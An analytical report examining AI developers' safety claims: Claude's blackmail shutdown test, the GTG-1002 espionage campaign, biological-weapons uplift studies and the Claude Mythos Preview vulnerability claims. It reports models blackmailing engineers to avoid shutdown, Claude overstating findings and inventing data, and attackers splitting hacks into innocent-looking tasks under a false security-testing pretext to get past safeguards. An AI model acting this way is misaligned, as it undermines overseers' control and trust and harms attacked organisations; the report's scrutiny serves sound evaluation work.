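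Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This result is limited evidence of safety. The company had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than some later models. Models trained after Anthropic published the scenario may also have had descriptions of it in their training data. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions that Claude might take on its own initiative.

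### Other companies' models

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study that put models from many developers into fictional dilemmas of this kind. Some models from other companies also blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Opus 4 did so at rates of up to 96%. Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had already warned, "It's not just Claude," in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*.

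Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that other developers' models had the same fault, but the finding also reveals a problem with judging models by their developers' reports. David Manheim, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*, imagined that only one car company publicly tracked how many people its cars killed or injured. Its cars would look extremely unsafe, but the company would have the clearest incentive to improve them. Anthropic had mostly been unusually open about a shared fault, but readers of the May headlines could easily have concluded that Claude was more dangerous than other models.

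### The espionage campaign

The third story concerns a real attack. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic had detected the group in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

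The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. They chose the targets, pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, exploited them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. The attackers decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and which data to take.

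Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", a figure that depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the working time was therefore about 86 to 99% in both examples. Its share of major decisions would be far lower, because people approved every important escalation. Anthropic said it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. It is also unclear whether the humans' 10 to 20% includes building the system.

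Even an exact percentage would not measure uplift. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and a state-sponsored group can hire people to operate them. Claude probably made the campaign faster and cheaper, but Anthropic did not estimate what the group could have done without it. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That may be right, but this campaign is poor evidence for it, because the group was well funded and professionally coordinated and wrote its own attack software.

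Anthropic admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check all its findings, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The need for so much checking seems slightly at odds with the small share of the work credited to people.

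### From "tactical operations" to "the operation"

Anthropic itself began to overstate the figure in its publicity. Its web summary of the report, published under the same title, said that the attackers had used AI for 80 to 90% of "the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. The summary also kept only the milder half of the admission about errors, that Claude "occasionally" invented passwords or passed off public information as secret. It first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, so the original rate was hundreds of times too high.

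SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of "the intrusion lifecycle". The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Neither was careless, since Anthropic had said much the same in its summary.

Anthropic published little that outsiders could use to check its report. It named no victims, which is normal, since organizations rarely want others to announce that they were hacked. But it also published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which other organizations could have looked for in their own records. It didn't release any of the attackers' prompts or explain why it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was involved. However, Anthropic notified affected organizations and the authorities, so some people outside the company could confirm or dispute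 parts of its account.

AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations in 2026, which makes the abilities Anthropic described easier to believe. Those break-ins do not confirm how much of the earlier campaign Claude carried out, or who was behind it.

### What outsiders need to know

To judge an incident like these, an outsider needs to separate the model's contribution from everyone else's. The report therefore has to include the model's instructions and tools, and every point at which a person chose, corrected or approved something. It also has to include the number of attempts, counting failures, because a result selected from a hundred runs means something different from one that appeared in the only run. Any percentage should be accompanied by a definition of what was counted. The report should also include a comparison, such as the same scenario with a way out, another model,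 or people working without AI.

The table compares what each developer disclosed in its original report.

| Needed | GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | Claude Opus 4 and blackmail | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | Mostly omitted | Described, not printed | Described in outline |
| Human involvement | Omitted, apart from the prompt to reason out loud | Design of the scenario explained | Main decisions listed; total effort estimated |
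| Attempts and results | One example; final failure omitted | 84% of runs; number of runs not given | About 30 targets, "a handful" of intrusions |
| Comparison | None for the example | Earlier models, without figures | An earlier, less automated attack; none without AI |
| Evidence others could check | None | None for the blackmail test | None |

Real attacks are harder to document than tests, because publishing the attackers' methods could help other attackers, and victims have a right to privacy. A developer can still let an independent investigator see the evidence and publish a judgment on it. In the CAPTCHA case, outsiders learned how much help GPT-4 had received only because ARC, which ran the test, published its own notes.

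## Warnings about biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Most earlier warnings concerned a particular model that already existed. Amodei was mainly worried about future models, and he said when he expected them, so we can check his forecast.

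### A forecast for 2025 and 2026

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that some of the steps in using biology to cause harm require expert knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply that knowledge, and they concluded that existing systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected "in 2-3 years", Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces". He wrote that this could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

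The period Amodei named ended in July 2026, and the public evidence does not establish that any AI system could fill in all the missing pieces by then. In the largest laboratory experiment, held in the summer of 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without it. But Amodei forecast a substantial risk, not a certainty, and gave no percentage, so the lack of proof doesn't make him wrong. He was right that models were moving toward this capability, and within two years Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model they could no longer confidently place below their own thresholds for biological danger.

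Amodei had warned only of what could happen without guardrails, and both companies added guardrails to those models. His forecast can still be tested, because developers can switch the guardrails off and see what the models could tell users without them. His condition is therefore not much of an excuse if the capability never appeared.

A bigger obstacle is that Amodei never said publicly which pieces were missing. He described Anthropic's findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy is easy to defend in this field, but outsiders can't check whether later models supply the missing pieces without knowing what they are.

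Amodei predicted that more people might become able to carry out a biological attack, not that one would happen, and most people with that ability would never want to use it. The distinction soon blurred. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that several of them had "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, according to The Washington Times (2023). The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave only the early end of Amodei's range, "as little as two years". Amodei may have dropped the condition about guardrails himself when he spoke, since it is missing from his remarks as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

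No large biological attack involving AI is publicly known, but three years without one is very weak evidence about the risk. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the American research organization RAND, cites a database that lists 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of 209,706 terrorist attacks. More than half of the 36 killed nobody. The average is about two biological attacks every three years. If AI had doubled that rate, one would expect about four, most of them still without deaths, and the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

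### The first measurements

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Neither found that the model gave people a statistically significant advantage.

For the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts in biology and in security then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two ratings by taking the square root of their product, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. A plan rated 9 for one and 1 for the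 other would score 3, rather than the average of 5.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

The comparison group had only four teams, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added two teams that had models but little experience with either biology or AI, and these came last and third from last out of 15. A third added team, skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), came first, but the researchers credited its careful reading of scientific papers. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the results of the teams that used it partly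 reflected its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 individuals. Fifty had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written research questions, typically in about three hours total. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

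With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Without this correction, a researcher who tests twenty useless treatments at the usual 5% level can expect one to look effective by chance. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It also argued that conventional statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives, whereas in a test for danger a false negative may do much more harm.

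The students may have gained less because they used a different version of GPT-4, rather than because they had less training. OpenAI gave the experts a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both organizations might have overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models did not increase the risk of biological attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, although it had tested only how well people could plan them. Walsh's criticism of RAND is fair, because a comparison of 12 teams can miss a real difference. RAND's exaggeration made the models seem safer than its test had shown. The two studies do suggest that the models of 2023 gave people no dramatic advantage in planning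 or research, which fits Amodei's description of them as incomplete and unreliable.

In 2025 RAND published a paper by different authors that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) wrote that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Models had improved greatly since 2023, so both papers could be right about the models they examined. But Brent and McKelvey based this statement on examples of models giving good guidance, which cannot show how much further a person would get with a model than without one.

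### Stronger safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, as a precaution. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 could do this, but the policy also required the safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not found to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

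Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons for the doubt. Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic therefore distinguished between its models instead of applying the strictest rules to all of them.

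However, soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to strengthen the safeguards for its next top model, even if its tests had not settled whether the model needed them. It expected to need them before long and wanted practice in running them. Its use of the safeguards for Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model was.

The safeguards included programs that screened users' requests and the model's answers for a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It expected the screening to block some legitimate questions and to require moderately more computing. Anthropic said it might remove the new protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

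OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High in biology if it can "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this. It explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together move a model past it. This is a sensible reason for caution, because a company that waited for a single large improvement might never see one.

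The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored above the average human on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but so did GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High. On questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It did best where it could search. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding the right publications. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

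OpenAI also asked seven specialists to try a version that didn't refuse requests for three to five hours each. They thought it could help people substantially, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the system's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience. They worried about a resourceful, persistent beginner, but thought the system would most clearly help people with more training than the novices described in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI designed its safeguards to stop experts as well as novices from getting dangerous help.

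Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company couldn't "say for sure" that the system would enable a novice to do severe biological harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Both companies' decisions look reasonable given what they knew at the time. They released their models and accepted some blocked questions and extra computing to reduce a possibly small chance of an enormous loss. When a precaution has such small drawbacks, the rule for withholding a model supports taking it even if the probability of harm is low.

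Some of the public received a stronger message from the headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), which presented the increase in risk as established, although the article's first sentence said only that the model "might" raise it. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, kept the uncertainty and praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

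OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025, in almost the same words. Repeating a precautionary rating makes sense if the new model is at least as capable as the old one. But outsiders learn less from each repetition, because a developer that could not rule out a danger in one model usually cannot rule it out in a more capable one.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Good answers to written questions do not prove that a beginner could use them in a laboratory. The few earlier published experiments on this involved ten people or fewer or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger experiment, run from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

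Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. One of these models was Opus 4, for which Anthropic had introduced its stronger safeguards the month before. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions for five standard laboratory tasks, which together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. The people assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

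Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This result is no evidence that the models helped, but there were too few successes to conclude that they didn't.

Other results slightly favored the models. People with models succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without them. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

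Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, if 20% of beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with a language model. The interval for that figure runs from about 15%, which is lower than with the internet alone, to 52%, which is more than double.

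The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without language models and 40.4% with them. So few succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if language models doubled the odds of success.

Outside forecasters had also overestimated how often the beginners would succeed. A group of specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The results make an effect that large seem less likely but do not rule it out.

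The participants' opinions are a reason to distrust impressions of uplift. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Developers can similarly misjudge uplift when they infer it from test scores, because a model that answers an expert's question well can still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

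Beginners were the right people to study, since OpenAI's threshold concerns novices and Anthropic's concerns people with a basic technical education. But the trial provides little evidence about graduate students, whom OpenAI's specialists expected to benefit more, or about organizations that can hire scientists. The task may have been easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

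Developers have also released much more capable models since the trial. The newest models in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in its final weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could not rule out that their models would give meaningful help to people with limited training. The trial does little to discredit that statement, because after eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 people, Hong and colleagues could not rule out that language models doubled a beginner's chance of success. The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but neither company had claimed that they could.

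### Claims about newer models

Anthropic made a more definite claim in June 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

The claim about well-resourced groups came a month before the end of the two to three years in Amodei's forecast, and it fits that forecast better than the doubtful ratings of 2025 did. But he had warned about a much wider range of people becoming able to attack, and a well-resourced group may already be able to hire the experts it needs. Hong and colleagues studied beginners and older models, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's claim.

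RAND's assessment has changed as well. In January 2024, Mouton and colleagues concluded that language models could not usefully help plan a biological attack. In August 2026, another RAND report described biological weapons made with AI as a potentially catastrophic risk, but a manageable one if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Amodei told the Senate something similar in 2023, including the condition about safeguards.

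## Claude Mythos Preview: the claim and the dispute, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's most important software, and gave figures. In 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons, the company had said only that it could not rule out a danger. Within a day or so of the Mythos announcement, skeptics called it overblown. Anthropic, outside testers and people who maintain the software have since published enough to check many of the claims.

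### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

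Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations, as it reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it said it would move the project's members into a broader access program for security professionals.

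Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps with less care, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It wanted to give defenders a head start. It also hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

Some of the reaction went much further than Anthropic's own claims. Thomas Friedman wrote in *The New York Times* that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organization and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Commentators also revived the phrase "too dangerous to release", familiar from GPT-2, although the phrase does not appear in Anthropic's announcement.

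### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a program or input that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. A patch is the developers' fix for a vulnerability.

Many vulnerabilities are of little use to an attacker, including some of Anthropic's own examples. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, but Anthropic thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. A 17-year-old flaw in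 another operating system, FreeBSD, was much more serious. The model found it and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of certain servers.

All three flaws were real. But three good examples chosen by the developer reveal little about the thousands that Anthropic did not describe.

### Counting the thousands

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a technical post published the same day, explained how Anthropic had arrived at its number. Many copies of the model searched different parts of each program for flaws, and another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Anthropic then passed the most severe findings to security contractors, who checked them by hand before anyone contacted the software's maintainers.

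The contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest of the findings were similar, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, but they admitted that they could not be certain of this. The main announcement omitted this caveat and presented the thousands as already found.

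Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* focused its criticism on the 198 reviews. That number would be enough if the sample were random, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But Anthropic's sample was not random, because the contractors received the findings that looked most severe, and those may well have been the clearest ones.

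Later reviews suggest that the sample was too favorable. In a May 22 progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. The reviewers therefore agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings on at most 69% of the real vulnerabilities, compared with 89% in April.

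The model therefore rated its findings as more serious than they were, and in April Anthropic underestimated by how much. The word "thousands" is still accurate, because if 62.4% of all 6,202 are truly high or critical, the total for open-source software alone is nearly 3,900. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand such flaws in their own software, but that figure comes from the partners' own counts, which outsiders cannot check.

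The claim about "every major operating system and web browser" is also hard to check, because several of these are closed-source and Anthropic's public tallies cover only open-source projects. Apple and Microsoft were partners and could have contradicted a false claim about their products. That is some reason to believe the claim, but weaker evidence than a published list of flaws would be.

### What reached the maintainers

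Anthropic began publishing running totals in May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, reproduces the first totals, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the figures for November 2. The table compares the totals on the two dates for flaws of every severity.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
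| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after human review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models, so it does not measure Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals that month after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

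Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Some of the reports were probably unimportant, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, also had more reports than they could handle. Several told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The low share of flaws patched is therefore weak evidence about how many were real, and the reviewers' judgments are a better guide.

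In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity examined the public ledger about three weeks after it appeared. Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, but the ledger showed only 27 fixed findings. The FreeBSD flaw, the most impressive example from April, was missing. For some findings, the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so someone else may have found the flaw first. Garrity calculated that at the pace so far, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog.

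Garrity's criticisms were about bookkeeping and did not show that Anthropic had invented anything. Anthropic has since corrected some of the faults, and the FreeBSD flaw now appears on the dashboard. But in April, outsiders had no such record. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy meant readers had to take most of the claim on trust.

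### False alarms

Security researchers complained most persistently that Anthropic had not said how often the model was wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, noted that Anthropic gave neither false-positive rates nor a comparison with existing automated tools, according to the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer wrote in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that he searched the model's 244-page system card and found no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

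The rate of false reports matters because each one takes an expert's time to check. A small team can work through a list of 100 flagged flaws if 90 are real, but may do better without the tool if only 5 are. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by David Lie and the security researcher Bruce Schneier, called the 198 reviews impressive but incomplete for this reason. The reviews measured agreement about severity, not how many of the model's unfiltered reports were mistaken.

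This criticism was correct in April, and Anthropic has since answered a good part of it. The May figures imply that 9.4% of the severe findings that reviewers checked were false, and by November the rate for all reviewed findings had fallen to 5.8%. These are good results, even though Anthropic hired the reviewers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the rate somewhat understates the share of reports that were not useful. By November, reviewers had seen only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic chose which ones to send them.

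Reports from software maintainers vary widely. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and its staff thought the model gave fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic cited both results in its May report, and it had an interest in choosing favorable ones.

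Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, had a much less impressive result. According to AI Productivity, the model flagged five problems in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. If each report had a 90.6% chance of being real, a batch of five would contain one or no real flaws less than once in two thousand tries, so the model's accuracy must depend heavily on the software. Stenberg attributed the result to earlier tools having already found most of the accessible flaws in curl, and he thought Mythos Preview had done about as well as those tools.

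Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools remains mostly unanswered. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. They did not say what a good team with conventional tools could have found for the same money.

### Small models and the same flaws

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that publicly downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, at least in a simplified setting. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had made a similar point. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, cited Delangue's remark and an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav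 Fort.

Much of the argument about open models depends on a single experiment by Fort. A reader of Newport's article pointed out that the head of Hugging Face had been describing that experiment. Schneier relied on it too, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several other skeptics who cited it.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and asking whether it was secure. He also told them how the function fitted into the larger system. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of words). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one model fully worked out how it arose, and another confidently labeled the code safe.

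Finding a flaw in one function is much easier than finding it in an operating system. Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files, most of which contained nothing of interest, whereas Fort had already selected the right code. He acknowledged this and wrote that his experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw by themselves.

A follow-up test, prompted by a critic, weakened the result further. Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored perfectly on the unrepaired code, so that score is weak evidence that most of these models can recognize the flaw. One open model answered correctly in all its runs on both versions.

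Fort argues that the system around a model, which picks out the code to examine and filters the answers, matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, which gives him a commercial reason to say so, but by April it had also found more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later scanner built on small models, which the company tested on both flawed and patched code. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claimed that AISLE, using widely available models, matched Mythos Preview at finding zero-days.

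If AISLE is right, Anthropic overstated how far ahead its model was at finding flaws, because experts could get similar results with cheaper models and more work. The danger would still be real. If attackers can already do much of this with downloadable models, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic said, and restricting one model prevents less of it. Marcus and Newport used the experiment to argue that people should worry less, but that conclusion does not follow from it.

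### How new was the ability?

Newport's main argument was that earlier models could already find such flaws. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 found over 500 exploitable zero-days, some decades old, and described them in almost the same words it later used for Mythos Preview. Newport also cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities. He was right that the ability to find flaws was not new in April.

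Newport then asked how much better the new model was. Anthropic had reported that it scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that the new model failed about half as often, which sounds like a bigger improvement. Neither description does much to answer Newport's question. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had become too good for most of their benchmarks to be informative, and that tests using known flaws can reward a model for remembering published answers.

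The larger change was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another Anthropic test, the models tried to crash open-source programs from roughly 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none.

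Marcus objected, correctly, that the Firefox test was much easier than a real attack. It left out defenses including the browser's sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote. But elsewhere in the post they wrote that all the exploits they discussed worked with every defense enabled, which was not true of the Firefox test. They may have meant only the attacks on unknown flaws described in that part of the post, but the sentence could easily mislead a reader.

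The test target had no sandbox, so the 181 successes were not 181 ways to attack Firefox users, although Schneier and Lie called them "usable attacks". Both models faced the same weakened target, so the missing sandbox does not explain why Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 only twice. That gap is hard to reconcile with Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

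Anthropic made stronger claims that nobody outside the company could test in April. It wrote that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. For several such exploits, it published a hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove that a document existed on a certain date. This was a sensible way to commit itself without helping attackers, but as Carlini and colleagues conceded, a hash does not show whether the document contains what its owner says.

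They also wrote that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had woken up to a complete, working exploit. If that result is typical, the model greatly helps people who could not otherwise write an exploit. But they did not say how many engineers tried or how many failed, and an engineer at an AI company is not an ordinary beginner.

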